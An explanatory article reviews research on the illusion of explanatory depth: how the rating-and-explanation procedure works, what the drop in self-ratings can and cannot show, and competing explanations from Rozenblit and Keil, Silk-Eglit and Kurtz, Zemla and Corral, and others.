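# The illusion of explanatory depth: how far people overrate their understanding of devices and systems

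## What the experiment asks people to do, and what it measures

The illusion of explanatory depth is the tendency to believe that one can explain how something works in more detail than one can. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named it in 2002, in a paper about how well people understand devices such as zippers, and natural phenomena such as tides. Other researchers have since looked for it in people's understanding of government policies, historical events and mental disorders. Most have used a version of the same short procedure, and much of the disagreement about the illusion is about what that procedure measures.

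One example comes from a writer on the website Meaningness, who read Rozenblit and Keil's paper and then tried to explain how a can opener works. The explanation got some details wrong and left out significant parts. The writer then played with two ordinary crank-turned openers and found that they worked on completely different principles. The writer had used both for years without noticing this, because the hand does the same thing with each. The writer lowered the rating of that original understanding from 6 to 3.

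### Three things called understanding

The writer knew all along what a can opener is for and how to use it, which is functional understanding. The gap was in mechanistic understanding, which is knowing how a thing's parts act on one another to make it work. In one common kind of can opener, turning the handle turns a toothed wheel, which grips the can under its rim and drives it round past a blade.

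In ordinary English, "How does this work?" can mean either "How do I use this?" or "What mechanism makes this work?" Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, give the example of someone who asks the question while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. That person wants operating instructions, and an explanation of short-range radio waves wouldn't help, even though it would literally answer the question.

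Understanding a device also includes being able to say what would happen if a part were different. Suppose somebody files the teeth off a can opener's wheel. The handle still turns and the blade still pierces the lid, but the can slips instead of rotating, so the cut gets no longer. Filing off the teeth is an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of a system, made to see or control what follows. A person might be able to name the parts and say where they go, yet still be unable to work out what this intervention would do.

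In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, the philosopher Petri Ylikoski (2009) bases his whole account of understanding on that ability. He takes understanding to be knowledge of what depends on what. Someone who has it can draw correct inferences about the thing, many of which answer what-if questions, such as what would have happened if the wheel had been smooth, or what will happen if I squeeze the handles harder.

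People can show such understanding in different ways, and Ylikoski attaches a rough measure of depth to each:

- They can control the thing. The more of its failures they can repair, the better they understand it.
- They can predict it. Understanding is deeper when the predictions are more precise and hold over a broader range of circumstances.
- They can explain it, and here the measure is how many questions they can answer and how varied the questions are.

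Ylikoski does not treat any one of these abilities as the whole of understanding. Control cannot be the final test, for instance, because nobody can intervene on the past. A person may also handle a device well, or predict what it will do, without being able to put the knowledge into words. A cook who squeezes harder when the wheel of her can opener starts to slip understands something about it, whether or not she could write it down. Scientific understanding is the only kind for which Ylikoski insists that people be able to state what they know.

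He also separates understanding from the *sense* of understanding, the feeling of having grasped something. This feeling gives people the confidence to try things and helps them decide when to stop looking for more information. But it is fallible, because people can have either the feeling or the understanding without the other. When a psychologist asks people to rate how well they understand a zipper, their answers depend on this feeling or on a quick judgement based on it.

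### The procedure

Participants first learn to use a scale from 1 to 7. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, based her instructions on Rozenblit and Keil's and prints them in full. The instructions use a crossbow as the sample device and describe what three people might know about it.

People should rate their understanding of a crossbow as 1 if they know only what it looks like and that it shoots arrows. They should answer 4 if they know that it is a fixed bow and arrow, that it has more power than a normal bow because the user can pull the string extra hard and trap it there, and that a trigger releases it. They should answer 7 if they know that the bow is a stiff but flexible piece of metal on a block; that a lever, pulley or crank helps draw the wire back; that a pin connected to the trigger then holds the wire; and that pulling the trigger swings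 the pin down and frees the wire, so that the bow springs back and passes its energy to the arrow. Each level comes with a diagram.

So the scale puts knowing only what a device does at the bottom. Going by the crossbow examples, someone who has opened many cans but has no idea how a can opener works should give herself a 1. The top rating doesn't require an engineer's knowledge. According to the instructions, an intelligent layperson who has read and understood a good description in a reference work probably has level 7 knowledge.

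People then give their first ratings for a long list of items. The original list had 48, according to Gaviria and Corredor's *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024), while Wilson's first experiment used twelve household devices. In her instructions, Wilson asks people for first impressions and tells them to go through the list as quickly as possible. She does not mention that they will have to explain anything later, so they have no reason to think they must defend their ratings.

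Next the experimenter selects a few of the items, four in the original version, and asks people to write an explanation of each. Under Wilson's prompt, they must give every detail they know, from the first step to the last, and state "precisely how each step causes the next step in one continuous chain". "You turn the handle and the lid comes off" would be a poor answer because it leaves out everything in between. People may take their time over the explanations, which they could not do with the first ratings.

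Straight after explaining an item, the person rates her understanding of it again on the same scale, then moves on to explain the next. In a 2023 paper, Meyers and colleagues instead had people explain a single item and then re-rate all six together on one page. Wilson thinks this layout encourages people to compare the items rather than concentrate on the one they have just explained.

The original procedure had further steps that many accounts leave out. After the second rating, people answered a diagnostic question about the item, which Ylikoski describes as one that experts consider central to understanding the system. For a can opener, such a question might be why the can turns when the hand moves only the handle. People then rated their understanding again. Finally, they read an expert's short but thorough explanation of the same item and gave one more rating. Until then, their only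 example of a full explanation had been the one for the crossbow.

The wording of these later ratings matters. In Ylikoski's description, people re-rate how much they knew at the start. In Wilson's second rating, they rate how well they feel they understand the item now. Straight after people give their own explanation, the two ratings will often be the same, since nobody has given them any new information. After an expert's explanation, the ratings can differ widely. The writer with the can openers lowered the rating of the original understanding from 6 to 3, but rated the new understanding, gained by handling the can openers, at 6. An experimenter who asked only about present understanding would have found no change.

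### What the drop in ratings can and cannot show

The usual measure of the illusion is the drop from the first rating to the second.

| Device | First rating | Second rating | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipper | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Can opener | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Flush toilet | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Lock | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean | 4.5 | 3.25 | 1.25 |

Her mean drop of 1.25 excludes the devices she rated but never explained. Researchers have traditionally averaged such means over many people, and Wilson objects that this hides how much ratings vary from device to device. Even her own mean hides that variation, since none of the four devices she explained fell by exactly 1.25 in her ratings, and the can opener did not fall.

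The experimenter has learned that this participant thinks less of her understanding than she did some minutes ago. Wilson takes such a fall to show also that the explanation has broken the illusion, and that she is now aware of how little she understands. That may well be right, but it assumes that the second rating is more accurate than the first. The two ratings can't establish this, because both come from the same person judging herself.

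The drop in her ratings doesn't show whether she overrated herself at first, or by how much. Suppose an expert questions her about all four devices and grades her knowledge on the crossbow scale. If her mean grade is 3.25, her first ratings were 1.25 points too high on average, and trying to explain the devices corrected them. If it is 4.5, her first ratings were right on average, and trying to write out the explanations made her underrate herself. If it is 2, she overrated herself by 2.5 points at the start and still overrates herself by 1.25 at the end. The drop is the same in all three cases. A drop of zero doesn't show that a rating was accurate, either. She gave the can opener a 4 both times and may have been wrong both times.

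To find an error, a researcher therefore needs measured comprehension, meaning understanding as scored by a test rather than by the person's own rating. The written explanations are one possible source. Wilson had research assistants count the causal links in each explanation, where a complete link has a part that acts, an action, and a part acted on, as in "The wheel grips the rim." The count is a useful check on how much causal detail a person produced, but subtracting it from a rating does not give an error, because nine links do not correspond to any particular point on a 7-point scale. And if Ylikoski is right, a written explanation brings out only part of what a person may understand. The cook with the slipping wheel would score badly in writing, but she might do better on a test that asked what the opener will do if someone changes a particular part. A person who writes fluently about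 gears and levers could do worse on that test than in writing.

Measuring calibration and overconfidence also requires a test of this kind. Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. If someone answers a hundred questions, says she is 80 percent sure of each answer, and gets 80 right, she is perfectly calibrated at that level. People are overconfident when they are surer, on average, than their accuracy warrants, as she would be if she got only 60 right.

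A person can be badly calibrated without being overconfident overall. Suppose she is 90 percent sure of her answers to half of the questions and 50 percent sure of the rest, and gets 70 percent right in each half. Her average confidence and her accuracy are both 70 percent, so she is not overconfident overall. But she is no more likely to be right when she is more confident.

Writers on the illusion sometimes use these words more loosely. Zemla and Corral, for example, treat a smaller drop between the two ratings as a sign of better calibration. In the strict sense it isn't, because a person's ratings can stay the same and be wrong both times. A rating from 1 to 7 is also not an estimate of the chance of being right. Someone who gives herself a 5 for zippers has not said how many questions about zippers she expects to answer correctly. To measure her calibration, a researcher has to ask her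 how sure she is of each answer and then mark the answers.

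## The first view: people overrate mechanisms in particular

Suppose the participant who lowered her ratings for zippers and flush toilets would have done the same for the capitals of Europe, her mother's lasagne recipe and the plot of the last film she saw. Her lower ratings would then be little evidence about mechanisms in particular, because she might start every test confident and become less so by the end.

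In their 2002 paper, *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil argued that people overrate their knowledge of how things work far more than their knowledge of facts, procedures or stories. They looked for the drop with devices in the first six of their twelve studies, and with facts, procedures, film plots and natural phenomena in the next four. In the last two, they asked what makes people confident about a device to begin with, and what makes them overrate their grasp of it.

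### The studies of devices

The first participants were graduate students at Yale. Later groups were undergraduates, some of them at a less selective university. On average, each group rated their understanding of the devices lower after trying to explain them.

The test question and the expert explanation make the case stronger. Someone explaining a lock in her own words can choose to describe the key well and say little about the inside of the cylinder. A test question takes away that choice. In *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) followed the 2002 procedure with a manual air pump and asked people how pulling the handle gets air into the chamber. Anyone who had written only about pushing the handle down now had to explain the half of the cycle they had left out. Based on the 2002 work, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz decided in advance to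 treat the rating after this question as people's most accurate estimate of what they could explain.

In the 2002 studies, people rated their understanding higher again after reading an expert's explanation, so they were still willing to give high ratings when they thought they had learned something. This helps with a different worry, that people may mark everything down because they are discouraged after rating a long list, writing several explanations and struggling with a question about each.

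That doesn't show that either the low marks or the new high ones were right. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) cites later work in which people felt a false rush of insight when their understanding had not increased. Someone who has just read a clear page about locks may be feeling the same thing.

The drop itself is easy to reproduce with devices. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it in three studies with 607 people in total, having registered their plans beforehand. Wilson and Marsh (2023), in *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, took their devices from the 2002 list and had 51 students explain five of them. The mean rating fell from 4.23 to 3.54, a drop of 0.69 on the 7-point scale. They also reported what share of the students lowered, kept or raised their rating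 for each device. As numbers of students, those shares come to:

| Device | Rating fell | No change | Rating rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipper | 33 | 10 | 8 |
| Piano keys | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| Car ignition | 29 | 20 | 2 |
| Can opener | 21 | 20 | 10 |
| Flush toilet | 20 | 15 | 16 |

Of the 255 explanations, 133, just over half, led to a lower rating, and 42 led to a higher one. The flush toilet produced hardly any illusion. Almost as many students raised their rating as lowered it, and the average drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Perhaps some of them had once lifted the lid of a cistern to stop it running, and found as they wrote that they knew more than they had thought. Rozenblit and Keil's claim is about what people tend to do, so these exceptions don't refute it. But the size of the illusion clearly depends a good deal on which devices an experimenter picks.

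### What people notice when they explain

In Keil's account, people asked to explain cylinder locks, flush toilets or bicycles may name only one or two correct components, and may connect even those wrongly. They often don't notice the gaps in their knowledge until they try to explain. On this view, people lower their second rating because they have just seen that they can't explain the device well.

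If so, the drop should be larger when people think their explanation is worse. To test this, Wilson and Marsh asked the students six questions about each explanation after they had explained and re-rated all five devices. The students answered without looking back at what they had written. Three questions were about completeness: what percentage of the possible information they had produced, whether they had included all the big, important parts, and whether they had included all the small details. The other three were about accuracy, or how much of what they had written was correct. Two independent coders also counted the causal links in each explanation.

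Three of these seven measures predicted the change in ratings. Ratings fell further when students thought they had produced a smaller share of the possible information, when they thought they had left out big parts, and when they had written fewer causal links. Doubts about accuracy and a sense of having missed small details did not improve the prediction. A student could apparently suspect that some of her sentences about the piano were wrong and still rate her understanding almost as highly, provided her explanation seemed to include all the main parts.

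This fits the first view well, since someone with only a vague picture of a mechanism would find big pieces missing when she tried to explain it. But the students judged their explanations after they had lowered their ratings, so the influence may have run the other way. Someone who has just given herself a 2 for zippers may conclude that her explanation was incomplete. The count of causal links doesn't have this problem, because the coders made it from the text. Several of the students' judgements were also correlated, so it's hard to tell which of them mattered.

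People's explanations may also understate their knowledge, since they may know more about a zipper than comes to mind when an experimenter asks. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this by having 83 undergraduates explain a zipper and an air pump. Beforehand, some described what one example of the object looks like. Others listed things that share much with it but lack a crucial feature, then used each in a sentence about the similarities and differences. For a zipper, a person might list a row of buttons, which also holds two edges of cloth together but has no slider to join them in one pull. Such comparisons had helped people see a system's causal structure in other experiments, so the researchers predicted that comparing would lead to better explanations and higher ratings afterwards.

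They found the opposite. People who had made the comparisons lowered their ratings more than people who had described the object's appearance. The effect was clear for the zipper but too weak to be sure of for the pump. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz concluded that the explanations had stayed shallow despite the help. But their main evidence is people's own ratings, and someone who has just thought hard about how a zipper differs from buttons might write a better explanation and still judge it more harshly. Either way, this attempt to bring out hidden knowledge did not remove the illusion.

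### Facts, recipes, film plots and tides

The strongest part of Rozenblit and Keil's case is their comparison between kinds of knowledge. They used the same basic method each time but changed what people had to produce between the two ratings. For facts, people named the capitals of countries; for procedures, they said how to do things such as bake a cake or make an international phone call; and for narratives, they told the plots of films. Rozenblit and Keil also asked about natural phenomena, including tides and rainbows.

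As with devices, people's ratings of how well they understood natural phenomena fell after they tried to explain them. According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's summary of the results, the illusion was absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and narratives. So most people who discover that they can't explain a zipper can still judge quite well whether they know how to boil pasta.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people just think too highly of themselves, because someone who overrates her own mind in general should overrate her knowledge of recipes as well as her understanding of rainbows. It is also hard to explain by saying that writing long answers for a psychologist discourages people, since explaining how to bake a cake takes plenty of writing too. A written recipe even looks like an explanation of a device, as both list steps in order.

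Körner and colleagues studied whether feeling powerful makes the illusion worse, manipulating people's sense of power in some of their work and measuring it in the rest. Power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on the illusion for devices. This is some evidence that people overrate mechanisms in particular, since one would expect both to rise together if the illusion were just general overconfidence applied to devices.

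The comparison doesn't settle whether people overrate mechanisms in particular, because a recipe differs from a can opener in more than one way and Rozenblit and Keil could not hold everything else equal. People cook pasta every week, and they find out quickly when they have got it wrong. They also know what an experimenter means by asking how well they know how to make an international call, but they could take "how well do you understand a can opener?" to be about using one. The second view of the illusion starts from that ambiguity.

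Film plots, like mechanisms, are full of causes. In a film, a man might burn a letter, so his sister never learns that the train has left early, and she is still in the house when the police arrive. Someone who has seen the film can usually tell how much of this she remembers. So people don't overrate all causal knowledge, and causation alone can't explain why they overrate their understanding of mechanisms.

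### Why people might overrate mechanisms

Rozenblit and Keil proposed four causes, each meant to explain why people overrate their understanding of a zipper more than their knowledge of a film plot or a recipe.

One cause is that people mistake seeing a device's parts for knowing how they work. Someone holding a can opener can answer many questions about it by turning the handle and watching what happens. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people don't notice how much they rely on the object for these answers, so they think they have a detailed mental picture of the device. When an experimenter asks them to explain a can opener without one in the room, they have to rely on memory.

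In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers and colleagues summarize this cause a little differently, saying that people concentrate on the visible parts of a device and neglect the hidden ones. The two descriptions involve different mistakes. Someone who thinks she understands a lock because she knows the keyhole and the bolt has overlooked the parts she has never seen. With a bicycle, she has probably seen every part that makes it move, but she may still be unable to say where the chain runs. Keil includes bicycles among the things people explain badly, which suggests that people do make this second mistake.

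The 2002 data test this cause more directly than they test the others. In the last two studies, Rozenblit and Keil compared devices to find out what went with high first ratings and what went with overrating. Overrating was greatest for devices with a high ratio of visible to hidden parts. A device with eight visible parts and two hidden ones has a ratio of 4, and one with two visible and eight hidden has a ratio of 0.25. People may well know more about the first device, since they can see most of its parts, but their confidence seems to exceed their knowledge by a wider margin.

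The result is a correlation across devices, and devices with visible parts may differ from closed ones in other ways, such as being older, simpler or more familiar. In a cleaner test, some people would use a lock with a transparent case for a while, and others would use the same lock with an opaque case. Researchers would then take the locks away and compare each group's first ratings with what they could explain. Visible parts also cannot be the whole explanation, because people overrated their understanding of the tides, which nobody can pick up and examine.

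Rozenblit and Keil also suggest that people overrate their understanding because they confuse levels of explanation. Most devices can be explained at several levels. At the top level, the right key turns the cylinder of a lock and the wrong one doesn't. One level down, the cuts in the key lift a row of small pins to the exact height at which the cylinder is free to turn. A still lower level explains why the pins come back down when the key is removed. Someone who learns the first of these facts feels the satisfaction of having learned something true, and may take that feeling as a sign that she understands the rest. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* applies the same idea to natural phenomena: people wrongly assume that if they understand something at the level of observation, they also understand its mechanism. For example, a person who knows that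 the tide comes in twice a day, and that the moon has something to do with it, may think she knows how the moon causes tides.

This cause would explain why people overrate their understanding of the tides, where visible parts can't. Wilson and Marsh's results fit it less well. If people usually had the upper level right and lacked only what lies beneath, we might expect their ratings to fall when they felt they were missing details. Instead, ratings fell when people felt they were missing big parts. But people may disagree about what counts as a detail. A lock's pins, for example, are small, but the lock wouldn't work without them.

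It is also hard to tell when an explanation is finished. Naming the capital of Peru takes one word, a film ends with its last scene, and a recipe ends when the cake comes out of the oven. An explanation of a zipper has no such ending. The slider pushes the teeth together, but one can go on to ask why the teeth stay together after the slider has passed, why they don't separate when somebody pulls the cloth sideways, and why a zipper with one missing tooth splits open. Rozenblit and Keil thought that this makes it hard for people to test their own understanding, since they can stop after one step and feel that the explanation is complete.

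The last of the four causes is that people rarely have to explain how things work. Friends ask each other what happened in a film, how to get to the station and how long to cook the rice. People often learn from the results whether they knew the answer, since a wrong one can get a friend lost or burn the rice. Hardly anyone asks how a zipper works, so people asked to rate their understanding of zippers in an experiment have few past successes or failures to go by.

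Both of these last causes fit the comparison between kinds of knowledge. Film plots have endings and people often retell them, so either cause, or both, could explain why ratings for plots are more accurate. To separate the two, a researcher would need people who often explain a mechanism, such as bicycle mechanics who teach evening classes, or stories that have a clear ending but that nobody retells. If practice in explaining matters, the mechanics should judge their understanding of bicycles accurately, even though the explanation has no natural stopping point. If clear endings matter, people should judge their understanding of the stories accurately without ever having retold them.

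The four causes don't have equal support. Rozenblit and Keil tested the role of visible parts by comparing devices, and found the pattern they expected. For the other three, they argued why mechanisms should differ from other subjects. Their results agree with that argument, but other arguments could also explain them.

### Children

Adults have had years to pick up odd beliefs about what an educated person ought to know. If the illusion depended on these beliefs, young children might not have it. In *Knowing the Limits of One's Understanding* (2004), Candice Mills and Keil looked for it in children in kindergarten and grades 2 and 4, roughly five to ten years old. They ran two studies with 48 children each, one on mechanical devices and the other on procedures.

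The children in grades 2 and 4 showed a clear illusion for devices but none for procedures. So the contrast that Rozenblit and Keil found in adults is already there in seven-year-olds, who have had very little schooling in how machines work and have presumably not learned to bluff about it.

The kindergarten children did not show the same clear drop, probably because they could not recognise a bad explanation when they had just given one. A child who doesn't notice that she can't explain a device has no reason to change her rating, so it may stay the same and still be wrong, as with the can opener that got a 4 both times. The result could also mean that five-year-olds judge their understanding correctly and become worse at it later, but that seems unlikely. The subtitle of Mills and Keil's paper fits the first reading, since it refers to the development of an *awareness* of the illusion.

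In a later paper, Keil gives the example of a young child who may be certain that all birds fly, that penguins are birds, and that penguins can't fly. She can miss the contradiction because she keeps these beliefs apart. Keil adds that adults also hold contradictory beliefs, and that students who think they have understood a passage often overlook outright contradictions in it.

### Why coarse knowledge is often enough

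Keil does not think these findings show that ordinary people are hopeless at understanding the world, and he had been working on the reasons for some time. In 1998, four years before the paper on the illusion, Wilson and Keil, in *The Shadows and Shallows of Explanation*, called the surprising limits of what individual people can explain in everyday life the "shallows" of explanation. (This is Robert Wilson, not the Wilson who studied students' explanations with Marsh.) They observed that people explain things to each other all the time, but usually in less depth than one might expect.

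Keil (2010) asks how people can get by with such shallow knowledge. He calls people's informal understanding of the natural and artificial world "folk science". He thinks people can't each have a worked-out theory of how things work, because their theories are too full of gaps and contradictions. Some psychologists have replied that people hold only *framework* theories, which mark out broad areas, such as living things or solid objects, and the general kind of cause that operates in each. Keil accepts that people have something like this, but knowing that locks are among the things that work by pushing and blocking doesn't help much when a lock jams.

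He then points out that professional scientists have many of the same limitations. Cognitive scientists observed researchers in their laboratories and found that the researchers also had gaps in their models, which they covered with rough sketches. They relied on hunches and loose analogies, and sometimes found out late that two of their lines of reasoning conflicted. Their theories were much more refined than a layperson's but still incomplete. The researchers still made major discoveries while they were being observed.

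According to Keil, science succeeds because scientists don't each have to know everything. Most cognitive scientists who use brain scans have only a modest grasp of how the scanner's signals become the final images, and they trust the physicists and programmers who do know. A molecular biologist may depend on experts in X-ray crystallography, computing and organic chemistry to complete one small project, and each of those experts depends on others. The biologist needs a sense of whom to ask and whom to ignore, such as an astrologer with views about the brain. She also needs to recognise when she doesn't need an expert, as when she can see for herself that a cell is moving.

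Keil argues that ordinary people do something similar. A woman with a jammed lock needs to know to call a locksmith, not an electrician, and she can know this without having heard of pins. He presents three studies in his paper as showing that even young children who know very little about mechanisms can come to tell which areas would make a fruitful field of expertise. He considers folk science feasible if it helps people to intervene in the world more effectively and confidently, and to test and justify their beliefs. A person can meet that standard with coarse knowledge if she can also find the right expert.

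Keil's argument is a convincing defence of knowing little about locks, but a less convincing one of thinking that one knows a lot about them, because people have to notice that they need an expert before they can defer to one. A woman who gives herself a 6 for locks may take hers apart, where someone who gave herself a 2 would have called a locksmith. Still, the argument helps explain why the illusion lasts. If people can use their can openers and, with somebody else's help, can replace or repair most of what breaks, very little in daily life will show them that they can't explain how these things work. The third view of the illusion addresses the separate question of whether relying on other people's knowledge also causes people to overrate their own.

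### What the first view predicts

If Rozenblit and Keil are right, the illusion should be large for mechanisms and small or absent for knowledge without that kind of causal structure, regardless of who the participants are or how the experimenter phrases the first question. Their own studies support this difference between kinds of knowledge for the subjects they chose, but did not test the effect of phrasing. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz found that phrasing matters a good deal.

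The view also predicts that failing to explain a device should lower a person's rating for that device but barely change her ratings for others. Someone who has just failed to explain a zipper has learned nothing new about flush toilets, so only her zipper rating should drop much. If her toilet rating drops too, she is also drawing some wider conclusion about herself, which may account for part of the drop in her zipper rating. Meyers and colleagues have since found that explaining one thing can lower people's ratings of how well they understand other things, a result that belongs with the fourth view.

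## The second view: people rate what a thing does, not how it works

Someone who has opened hundreds of cans rates her understanding of a can opener as 6. She then tries to explain what makes the can turn, fails, and lowers the rating to 3. On the first view, she had overestimated her grasp of the mechanism. On the second view, she chose 6 because she was thinking about opening cans, which she understands well, and she thought about the wheels and blades only when she had to write about them.

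The instructions that Rozenblit and Keil used in 2002 told people to rate "how well you feel you understand each one", without saying what about each device they should understand. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz think that people therefore based the first rating on how well they understood what the device does, and the second, after the explanation, on how well they understood how it works. If someone's knowledge of how to use a can opener deserves a 6 and their knowledge of its parts deserves a 3, their rating will drop by three points even though both ratings were accurate.

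People can think about an object in terms of its physical workings or its purpose. To predict where a billiard ball will roll after another hits it, they need to think about physical objects and collisions. To explain why a keyboard's keys are where they are, they do better to think about what a typist needs. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suggest that people naturally think about purposes when an object was designed for one, as every device on the 2002 list was.

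The second view can also account for the results with recipes and film plots. Körner and colleagues point out that people are unlikely to confuse function with mechanism when they rate a procedure, because knowing how to cook pasta means knowing the steps. Asking how well someone knows a film's plot also has only one sensible meaning. So ratings for recipes and plots could hold fairly steady even if people judged their knowledge of mechanisms as well as they judge their other knowledge.

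Whether the woman with the can opener has an illusion depends on why she was thinking about opening cans. She may have reasonably taken the question to be about using the opener and answered it correctly, in which case a vague question produced the drop in her rating. Or she may have known that the psychologist meant the mechanism, but judged her grasp of it by how easily she uses the opener, without noticing the switch. Psychologists call this attribute substitution, in which people faced with a hard question answer an easier one instead. Someone who does this is overrating her understanding of the mechanism, so Rozenblit and Keil could accept this version of the second view as one more cause of the illusion.

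Either way, people should give lower first ratings, and show a smaller drop, if the experimenter gets them to think about the parts before they rate anything.

### Changing the question

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tried this with their 83 students. Some rated how well they generally understood fifteen objects, as in the 2002 studies. The others rated how deeply they understood the objects' physical-mechanical workings. The students then explained the zipper and the air pump, and the researchers measured how far ratings dropped from the first rating to the one after the diagnostic question.

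The mechanical wording made the drop smaller, by about 0.5 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) for the zipper and 0.7 for the pump. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz report that this wording reduced the illusion for the zipper and eliminated it for the pump.

This is the most direct evidence for the second view, because the objects and the task stayed the same and only the question changed. But the study used only two objects and small groups. The test that combines both objects also seems to count each student's zipper and pump as if they came from two different students, which overstates the strength of the result. The separate tests for each object avoid this problem, and both still show a smaller drop in ratings with the mechanical wording. Because nobody scored the explanations independently, the smaller drop shows that the students' ratings were more consistent but doesn't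 show whether they were more accurate.

The second view explains less well why ratings dropped more among the students who compared each object with similar things. They made the comparisons after giving their first ratings, so the comparisons can't have affected how they understood the first question. Comparing also seemed to increase the drop under both wordings, although the difference was just short of significance under the mechanical wording. So even students who had rated their understanding of the mechanism from the start may have lowered their ratings further after making the comparisons.

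Silk-Eglit and Kurtz noticed that these students listed buttons, Velcro and staples because they all hold things together, but seldom said *how* they do so. The exercise may have failed to bring out any causal knowledge. It was also harder than describing an object's appearance, and some students may have given a lower rating afterward because they struggled with it. If so, the rating after an explanation doesn't measure only mechanistic understanding either.

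A year earlier, Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla had changed the question in a similar way in *Missing the Trees for the Forest* (2010). They asked some people how well they understood how a ballpoint pen works, and others how well they understood how its parts enable it to work. According to Zemla, who also worked on the 2010 paper, and Corral, the question about parts led to lower ratings and a smaller drop. The second view also fits *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (2013), which found that explaining how a policy works undermined the illusion but listing reasons for supporting it did not.

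### Putting people in a concrete frame of mind

Alter and his colleagues proposed a broader explanation than a confusion between function and mechanism. They drew on construal level theory, the idea that people can think about the same thing abstractly, in terms of its gist, or concretely, in terms of its details. Someone thinking abstractly about a zipper could easily miss the gaps in her knowledge of it.

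In one experiment, people first did a writing task meant to change their frame of mind. Some wrote about *why* they do things such as driving a car, getting dressed or backing up a computer, and others wrote about *how* they do them, which should make people think more concretely. Everyone then went through the usual ratings and explanations, and the ratings dropped less among those who had written about how.

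The researchers found the same pattern in politics. Markman's *Do you really know why you hate the incumbent?* describes their study of Democrats and Republicans during the 2008 presidential primaries. People rated how well they understood the candidates' positions on issues such as immigration, health care and taxes, then tried to describe a position they thought they understood. Those in an abstract frame of mind were far too confident, while those in a concrete one showed no strong illusion.

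It's hard to see how confusing function with mechanism could explain this, because a candidate's position on immigration isn't a tool and has no moving parts for voters to overlook when they think about its purpose.

The results for devices also fit the second view poorly. Zemla and Corral point out that whether people wrote about why or how affected the size of the drop but not the first ratings. If two groups both start at 5, and one falls to 4 while the other falls to 3.5, they differ only in the second rating. But if the second view is right, the first rating is the misleading one, so a concrete frame of mind should have lowered it.

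Zemla and Corral offer two possible reasons why it didn't. One is that writing about how to drive a car means describing a procedure, which people can do without thinking about the engine. The other is that the training had already given people a detailed explanation of how a pen works, so they may have known that the ratings were about mechanisms. But if the training had made this clear, asking about the *parts* of a pen shouldn't have made a difference either.

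Körner and colleagues give reason to doubt the 2010 results themselves, based on six p-values from the paper's critical tests. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real effect, and researchers usually count values below .05 as significant. When an effect is real, very low values should be more common than values just under .05. Körner and colleagues did not find this pattern. The six values looked weaker than one would expect even from studies with only a one-in-three chance of detecting a real effect. The analysis uses few values and can't show which findings are unsound, but it is a good reason not to rely heavily on any of them.

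Körner and colleagues also looked for the link in their own data. For each of 25 everyday actions, they asked people to choose between an abstract and a concrete description, such as whether making a list is "getting organized" or "writing things down". In samples of 202 and 242 people, a preference for abstract descriptions was practically unrelated to the drop in ratings, with correlations of −.07 in one sample and within .04 of zero in the other. This was a looser test than repeating the why-or-how task, because the researchers measured how abstractly people were thinking but did not try to change it.

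*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports four tests, run by many laboratories, of construal level theory's claim that people think more abstractly about things that seem distant from them. The tests gave the claim only limited support. Making an event seem unlikely, which the theory counts as a form of distance, had almost no effect. Social distance had the opposite of the predicted effect, but this disappeared when the researchers corrected for a flaw in the answer options. None of the tests involved writing about why or how, so that task might still work for some other reason. The second view requires only that people think about using a device when they should be thinking about its parts, so it could be right even if construal level theory is wrong.

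### Showing people the parts

Zemla and Corral collected only the initial rating, without asking people for explanations or using a sample explanation to train them on the scale. In their first experiment, 329 undergraduates answered "How well do you understand how a ___ works?" for 41 devices, including a car, a stapler, a kite and an air fryer, on a 7-point scale from "Not at all" to "Extremely well". Half of the students saw an ordinary picture of each whole device, and the other half saw a picture of its parts, such as a car with its hood open or a stapler in six pieces.

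Students who saw whole devices gave a mean rating of 5.37, and students who saw the parts gave 4.22. The difference appeared for all of the 41 devices except a spray bottle. This 1.15-point difference was larger than the 0.69-point drop that Wilson and Marsh found after their students wrote explanations. The comparison is rough because the studies used different devices and scale labels, but a photograph had a surprisingly large effect.

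Zemla and Corral favour the explanation that the pictures made students think about mechanisms, but they admit that there are others. Someone who recognises only two of the six pieces of a stapler has evidence that she doesn't understand staplers very well, so it would be rational to lower her rating. If that is what happened, the picture lowered ratings in much the same way as a failed attempt to explain, and the result fits the first view just as well. The students may also have wondered what each part is *for*, which isn't quite the same as thinking about the mechanism. And because the pictures came from the internet, some showed parts in neat rows while others showed a jumble.

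The second experiment had no pictures, so students couldn't see unfamiliar parts. Zemla and Corral asked 381 students to rate the same 41 devices. Alongside each device, one group judged whether a statement about a mechanism was true or false, such as the false statement that scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. Another group judged statements about function, such as that people use alarm clocks to wake up on time. A third group only rated the devices. None of the statements mentioned any of the 41 devices, and the students didn't find out whether their answers were right.

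| What students saw or did | Mean rating of understanding |
|---|---|
| Pictures of whole devices | 5.37 |
| Pictures of parts | 4.22 |
| Questions about function | 5.10 |
| No questions | 5.11 |
| Questions about mechanisms | 4.84 |

Only the questions about mechanisms lowered ratings. This is what one would expect if people think about function without being prompted, though Zemla and Corral warn against concluding much from the function questions' lack of effect. The mechanism questions lowered ratings by about a quarter of a point, a much smaller effect than in the first experiment. Perhaps a statement about scars does little to make people think about the inside of a stapler. Or perhaps the pictures had their effect mostly by showing people unfamiliar parts, which would leave only a small effect for the second view to explain.

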